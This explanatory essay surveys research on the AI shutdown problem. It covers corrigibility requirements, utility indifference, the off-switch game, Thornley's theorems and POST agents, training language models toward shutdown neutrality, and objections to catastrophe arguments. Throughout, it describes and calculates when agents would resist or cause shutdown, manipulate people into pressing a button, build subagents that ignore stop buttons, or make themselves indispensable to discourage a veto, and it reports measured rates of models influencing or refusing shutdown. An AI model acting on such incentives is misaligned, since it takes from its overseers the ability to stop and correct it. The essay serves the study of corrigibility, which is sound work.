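Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out what a corrigible agent would have to do. Besides tolerating or assisting correction and shutdown, it would avoid deceiving its programmers, repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and pass all of this on to any agents it created. As a small test case, they imagined an agent with a shutdown button. They looked for a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome, that would meet five requirements:

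1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause one.
4. Any agents it builds also obey the button.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley describes the problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, neither prevents nor causes a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Without the last condition the problem would be easy, since an agent that never did anything would meet the other two.

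An obvious approach is to reward the agent for shutting down. Suppose it expects 10 points from its work and gets *c* points if it shuts down on request, and there is an even chance that someone will press the shutdown button. The agent can lower that chance to 10 per cent or raise it to 90 per cent, but doing either diverts effort from its work, which then earns only 9 points.

| What the agent does | Expected points | If *c* = 5 | If *c* = 10 | If *c* = 15 |
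|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the button alone | 5 + 0.5*c* | 7.5 | **10** | 12.5 |
| Makes a press less likely | 8.1 + 0.1*c* | **8.6** | 9.1 | 9.6 |
| Makes a press more likely | 0.9 + 0.9*c* | 5.4 | 9.9 | **14.4** |

The agent leaves the button alone only if *c* is between 7.75 and 10.25. If interfering loses the agent a tenth as much, the range shrinks to between about 9.8 and 10.0. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that too low a reward leads the agent to prevent a press and too high a reward leads it to cause one. Setting the reward too high can be as dangerous as setting it too low, because an agent that can't reach its own button might deliberately do harm to make people press it.

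In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose agents whose only final goal is to be shut down. Such an agent would have little use for the power and resources that other goals require. If it gained a dangerous ability, it might use that ability to shut itself down, which would alert its developers. It might also manipulate people into shutting it down, but Goldstein and Robinson argue that their design can overcome this risk.

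Even a well-chosen reward can soon become wrong. If the agent wins a contract that makes its work worth 20 points, a reward of 10 is too low, and the agent again has a reason to prevent the button from being pressed.

### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong's remedy, utility indifference, adjusts the reward as the agent's prospects change. (Safe interruptibility, which he later defined with Laurent Orseau, applies a related idea to agents that learn.) Let *U*<sub>N</sub> score the agent's normal work and *U*<sub>S</sub> score how well it shuts down. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent maximises

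- *U*<sub>N</sub> if nobody presses the button
- *U*<sub>S</sub> + *f* if someone does

where *f* = E[*U*<sub>N</sub> | no press] − E[*U*<sub>S</sub> | press]

E[… | …] is the score the agent expects in that case, and *f* is its compensation. If a safe shutdown scores 3 points and the work is worth 10, the compensation is 7. If the work becomes worth 20, it rises to 17. The agent expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button, so it won't give up even a fraction of a point to change the chance of a press. It still shuts down properly when someone presses the button, because nothing it does afterwards can change the compensation.

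This design fails the fourth requirement. Suppose the agent is writing the software for a crane, and making the crane obey the stop button takes effort worth 1 point.

| | Nobody presses | Someone presses, before compensation | Compensation | Someone presses, after compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crane obeys the button | 9 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Crane ignores the button | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

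The agent builds a crane that ignores the button because that takes less effort. The compensation cancels any penalty for an unsafe shutdown, however severe. Soares and colleagues think this would be hard to fix, because the balancing that makes the agent indifferent also causes the fault. Armstrong's own version avoids this fault, but his agents act as if they held false beliefs and can take bad gambles.

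The agent can also gain by arranging when a press happens. In an example by Soares and colleagues, it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the toss, it expects 5 points. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The agent then expects 10 points if the button isn't pressed, and the compensation raises its expected score after a press to 10 as well. It therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't make heads more likely. By the same reasoning, it would remove an arm that pressed the button after heads. Soares and colleagues suggest that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix this second fault.

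### The off-switch game

An agent that is indifferent to shutdown learns nothing when someone presses its off switch, although people usually stop a machine because something is wrong. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses that fact to give the agent a reason to accept shutdown. The robot in the paper tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to allow it or switch the robot off.

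Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If she always judges correctly, she permits the good actions and stops the bad ones, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

If she errs with probability ε, she permits only a share 1 − ε of the good actions and lets through a share ε of the bad ones. Deferring is then worth

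0.6 × (1 − ε) × 10 − 0.4 × ε × 10 = 6 − 10ε

| Her error rate, ε | Value of deferring | The robot's best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | Defer |
| 0.1 | 5 | Defer |
| 0.3 | 3 | Defer |
| 0.4 | 2 | Either defer or act |
| 0.5 | 1 | Act |

The limit of 0.4 is the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. When the possible gain and loss are equal and the action is more likely good than bad, the robot should defer only to someone who errs less often than it would. A robot that is 95 per cent sure would overrule anyone who errs more than 5 per cent of the time. Larger possible harms make the robot more willing to defer. If a bad action would lose 100 points instead of 10, the same robot would defer to anyone with an error rate below about 34 per cent.

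Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never gains by disabling its off switch if the person always chooses what is best for her. But if the robot is certain what she wants, it has no reason to defer to anyone who might err. They don't think this is always a fault, since a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. It is more worrying in other machines, because a robot's reason to accept shutdown weakens as it becomes more certain of its own judgement, whether or not that judgement is right.

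Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extend the calculation to any beliefs the robot may have and to people who make some kinds of mistake more than others. Deferring is worth

*p*⁺*r*⁺*e*⁺ + *p*⁻(1 − *r*⁻)*e*⁻

Here *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ are the chances that the action is good or bad, *e*⁺ and *e*⁻ are its average values in those cases, and *r*⁺ and *r*⁻ are the chances that the person judges each case correctly.

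Real reviewers often make one kind of mistake more than the other. Anthropic's testers approved 86 per cent of the dangerous commands they were shown. Suppose a reviewer does the same and also permits 97 per cent of good actions. In the example, deferring to her is worth 5.8 − 3.4, or about 2.4 points, only slightly more than the 2 points from acting at once. Even a short delay could cancel the benefit of asking her.

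Sven Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) gives two more reasons why a robot might not defer to a person. The robot might not value learning what she thinks, and even if it did, it might not be certain that her choice would reveal what she really wants.

Soares and colleagues had already described a deeper problem, in which the programmers misdescribe how the robot should find out what people want. Suppose they tell it to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction, expecting that they can correct it by showing their displeasure. The robot may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and willing to learn which. But it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because on its definition they would be making everyone worse off. Its uncertainty would help only if it also covered whether inner satisfaction was the right thing to maximise.

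### Thornley's theorem

Thornley's theorem covers agents with almost any goal. The agent can choose Prevent, which makes a press less likely, Leave, which does not affect the button, or Cause, which makes a press more likely. The chances of a press might be 10, 50 and 90 per cent. Thornley assumes six things about the agent:

- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
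- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It doesn't care whether it has tried to interfere with the button, only about what else happens.
- If it is indifferent between two outcomes, shifting probability from one to the other makes no difference to it.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- If it prefers A to B, it also prefers a higher chance of A and a lower chance of B.

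Under these assumptions, an agent always chooses Prevent if it prefers the outcome without a press, and Cause if it prefers the outcome with one. The three choices lead to the same two outcomes and differ only in how likely each outcome is. Since the agent doesn't mind interfering, it picks the choice that makes its preferred outcome most likely. It never picks Leave, because the chance of getting that outcome under Leave is always between the chances under Prevent and Cause.

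An agent with no preference about the button might leave it alone, but a second theorem shows why a useful agent will seldom lack such a preference. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can find from zero to five in either a short run or a long one. It prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent ranks any two outcomes or considers them exactly equal, each short run can tie with at most one long run. That allows at most six ties, so in at least 30 pairs the agent has a preference about how long it runs.

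Thornley's third theorem shows that a patient agent will often interfere with the shutdown button even though doing so uses time and computing power. If it would give up 50 facts today to discover 101 tomorrow, it would also give up 50 facts today to avoid a shutdown that would prevent it from discovering 101 tomorrow. The more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to avoid shutdown, but an agent with no patience is of little use.

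Designers could instead try to make the third assumption false by training the agent to dislike interfering with its shutdown button. Thornley doubts that this can give much assurance. Interference takes many forms, and the agent may learn to avoid only those that came up in training. The dislike might also be too weak to stop the agent when it has far more to gain than it ever did in training.

### An agent with no preference about when it stops

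Thornley's own remedy is to drop the assumption that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes agents with "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST. A trajectory is everything that happens up to the agent's shutdown. A POST agent prefers a short trajectory with five facts to a short one with four, but has no preference between either short trajectory and a long one with any number of facts.

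A POST agent has no preference between a short run and a long run, even after one of them improves slightly. A small improvement would break an ordinary tie. For example, someone who finds tea and coffee exactly equal will choose the tea if it comes with a biscuit.

Thornley argues that an agent with no preference about how long it runs won't give anything up to change how long it runs. He compares it to a customer who gets a free ice cream in a flavour chosen by a spinning wheel. If she has no preference among the flavours, she has no reason to bribe the seller to bias the wheel.

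In his main example, an agent that cares only about paperclips learns that people want to shut it down. If it resists, it gives up one paperclip now but is more likely to run for a second step.

| | Shutdown after one step | Shutdown after two steps | Average paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) | 1.8 |

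An agent that maximises its average number of paperclips resists shutdown. A POST agent compares only runs of the same length. If allowing shutdown gives it 1 paperclip instead of 0 in a short run and 3 instead of 2 in a long one, it allows shutdown.

The agent still has to be able to make plans that sacrifice something now for a larger gain later, as many good plans do. Thornley therefore adds a rule that the agent maximises its expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. Suppose it can deposit $1 in its user's account now, or invest and deposit $3 at the next step if it is still running. If each length counts equally, depositing now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

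The agent would still invest if there were a 99 per cent chance of shutdown before the investment paid off, although investing would then earn only three cents on average instead of a dollar. Designers can train the agent to give some run lengths less weight than others, but they have to choose the weights without knowing when they will want to stop it.

Thornley's proof applies only where resisting shutdown would leave the agent worse off for every length of time it might run before being shut down. He thinks this is almost always true but discusses exceptions. For example, the agent might build a factory on top of its only shutdown button because the site is convenient. Having several independent ways to stop the agent would make such an accident much less likely to prevent shutdown.

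A more troubling exception is an agent that takes successful resistance as evidence of its own power. Suppose this leads it to expect 10 paperclips in the long run if it resists, instead of 2. If the agent scores outcomes by their paperclips, the planning rule favours resisting, because 0 + 10 is more than 1 + 3. Thornley expects such an agent to resist only feebly, because succeeding with little effort would be even stronger evidence of power. He also suggests ways to make resistance less appealing to the agent, such as training it to dislike resisting, which would help even if the dislike were weak and unreliable.

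Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026, *Towards shutdownable agents*) tried to train this kind of neutrality into real systems. Their reward, DReST, shrinks when an agent keeps choosing runs of the same length, so the agent gets the most reward by varying the length and doing as well as it can at each one. Trained agents scored close to the maximum for both neutrality and usefulness on small grids where they collect coins and can press a button to extend the run.

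They also trained two language models, Qwen and Llama, and tested them on a new kind of problem in which the models could give something up to influence when shutdown happened.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where influencing it was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

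The results are encouraging because the models had not trained on such problems, but a neutral agent should never give up anything to influence its shutdown. The trained Qwen model's safety depends on how its operator runs it. If the program always takes the model's most likely choice, Qwen would influence its shutdown on about 1 per cent of these prompts. If the program picks at random according to the model's probabilities, as many programs do, the figure would be 30 per cent.

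### Putting deference first

Other designs let the agent prefer to keep working but rank deference above the task. An ordinary penalty doesn't achieve this, because an agent that loses 100 points for ignoring a stop request will obey when its task is worth 10 points but not when it is worth 1,000. A designer can prevent this by capping the task's reward below the penalty, or by using the task only to choose between equally deferential actions.

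Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses five separate scores, in order of priority: deference to people, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, limited side effects and the task. Nayebi proves that an agent with these priorities defers in a version of the off-switch game, and that its chance of breaking a safety rule stays limited if the errors in its learned scores are small. He also proves that no general method can determine whether an agent altered by an attacker will ever break the rules.

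*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) likewise treats shutdown as a game between a person and an agent and requires that blocking a requested shutdown never be the agent's best choice. The "non-Archimedean utilities" in its title are scores in which no amount of one good can make up for losing another.

If deference always comes first and outcomes are uncertain, even a one-in-a-billion chance of failing to shut down outweighs a whole day's work. Soares and colleagues warned that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could stop. A designer can tell the agent to ignore risks below some level, but then has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

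These designs are also limited by how well the agent recognises deference. They don't satisfy Thornley's third assumption, since the agent cares whether it interferes, and his doubts about training such an attitude apply here too. Ranking the score first makes it strong enough, but doesn't ensure that it covers kinds of interference nobody anticipated.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad questions whether the problem is as hard as this work suggests, at least where that work supports predictions of disaster. He observes that his dog prefers eating something disgusting to leaving it alone, but drops it when asked. The dog's preference depends on whether anyone has asked, and Thorstad argues that an agent's could too. Thornley's model has a button but no step in which people ask the agent to stop.

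Adding such a request could change the agent's choice in two ways. The agent might take the request as evidence that carrying on would be harmful, as in the off-switch game. Or, if it cares about people's wishes, it might consider ignoring a request worse than interfering with a button nobody has mentioned.

The theorem still applies to whatever the agent prefers after hearing the request, so whether it stops depends on how far the request changes its preference. Suppose the person errs 10 per cent of the time. An agent that was 60 per cent sure its action was good will now be 86 per cent sure it is bad, and will stop. An agent that was 99 per cent sure will still be 92 per cent sure the action is good. Unless it also cares about obeying, it will continue, even though people most need to be able to stop an agent when it is confident and wrong.

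Thorstad acknowledges that an agent with little concern for people's wishes might not respond to a request, but says that anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to give reasons to expect such agents. It is hard to build an agent that always does what people want, but he argues it doesn't follow that an agent would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

He makes a similar objection to the inference that an agent that resists shutdown would also cause a catastrophe. Staying switched on would help with many goals, but an agent may have several goals at once, and a catastrophe would ruin many of them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a related objection to the work of Alexander Turner and colleagues, which shows that agents would tend to avoid shutdown under many different goals. The paper argues that this work supports claims about shutdown, but not the claim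 that an agent would pursue its goals to the point of catastrophe.

Thorstad also rejects a 2023 argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training. If that were so, nothing the agent learned in training would carry over to new situations. But an agent that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one, and it may also apply what it learned about shutdown requests to new situations.

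Tests give some support to both sides. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) found that seven models together failed to comply with 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of requests they could verify, depending on the kind of task. In earlier experiments that Thorstad reviews, clearer instructions removed much of the resistance. Thorstad adds that resistance during a harmless task is weak evidence of what a model would do if continuing would cause a catastrophe.

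These objections weaken some arguments for catastrophe more than they weaken the case for a reliable way to stop an agent. Summer Yue needed to stop an agent that was deleting her email, and a warehouse needs to stop a robot that is about to hit someone. An agent that ignored one stop request in a hundred would be a serious problem in either case, even if it could never threaten humanity.

Thorstad's last objection is that Thornley's remedy makes an agent perform worse. On one of the coin grids, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent tends to press it and collect more coins, while a neutral agent picks each length half the time. If the short run earned 1 coin and the long run 100, the neutral agent would average 50.5. The grid's designer can make this loss as large as they like. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons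 that he will be better off not paying his taxes whether or not he goes to jail, forgetting that not paying makes jail more likely.

Thornley had already considered this kind of reasoning. The tax-dodger makes a mistake because he would rather pay and stay free than not pay and go to jail. A POST agent has no such preference between a short run and a long one, so it loses nothing by its own standards. Thornley also argues that a competent agent outside a simple grid will consider every run length possible, whatever it does. It then has no reason to choose a length at random, and it can still make long-term investments.

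This shows that the agent is consistent, but its user still loses the coins. Whether that matters depends on why the run would have ended. If somebody wanted to stop the agent, the user has to accept the loss so that people can stop it. If the run would have ended because of a flat battery, the user would want the agent to recharge. Designers would therefore have to define a trajectory's length by when people stop the agent, not by when it stops for any reason.

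### Does an external veto need a willing agent?

A stop mechanism that is separate from the agent can work without the agent's cooperation. Thornley's example is MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind. It has no information that people can shut it down and no way to prevent it, so its preferences don't affect whether it is shut down. A coding agent confined to a container is in a similar position if its operator can stop the container from outside and nothing inside can interfere with that command.

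The agent's preferences start to matter once it can affect the stop mechanism or the people who use it. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that even an agent with a benevolent goal could gain by making people less likely to use their veto. A goal of improving human welfare would rule out harming them, but the agent could still make itself indispensable to them. Clark assumes that the agent regards its goal as settled and sees no value in correction, and does not show how strong the incentive would be. Clark excludes agents with incomplete preferences, such as Thornley's.

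A separate stop also can't tidy up the agent's unfinished work. In the database migration, a willing lead agent could have reported which sub-agents it had and how far each had got. If it had delegated work to a system that its operator didn't know about, that report might have been the only way to find it. This is the practical value of Soares and colleagues' fourth requirement, the one that utility indifference fails to meet.

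An agent that is willing to shut down still needs a separate stop mechanism. It can crash before it acts on a request, or obey the wrong person, as one agent did when it shut itself down for a stranger using its owner's name.

Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", because a capable enough agent may find a way around any barrier. They would prefer that the agent never had an incentive to resist. But a barrier can remove much of that incentive by making resistance less likely to succeed. Suppose an agent expects 10 points from carrying on and would lose 1 point by interfering with its stop mechanism. If interfering raised its chance of carrying on by 40 percentage points, it would gain 4 points, which is more than it would lose. If the mechanism were separated from the agent well enough that interfering raised the chance by only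 1 percentage point, it would gain a tenth of a point, and even an agent that preferred to keep running would not interfere. If carrying on were worth 1,000 points, however, the same small chance would be worth 10 points and the agent would interfere. A stop secure enough for one task may therefore need to be much stronger when the same agent has more to gain.
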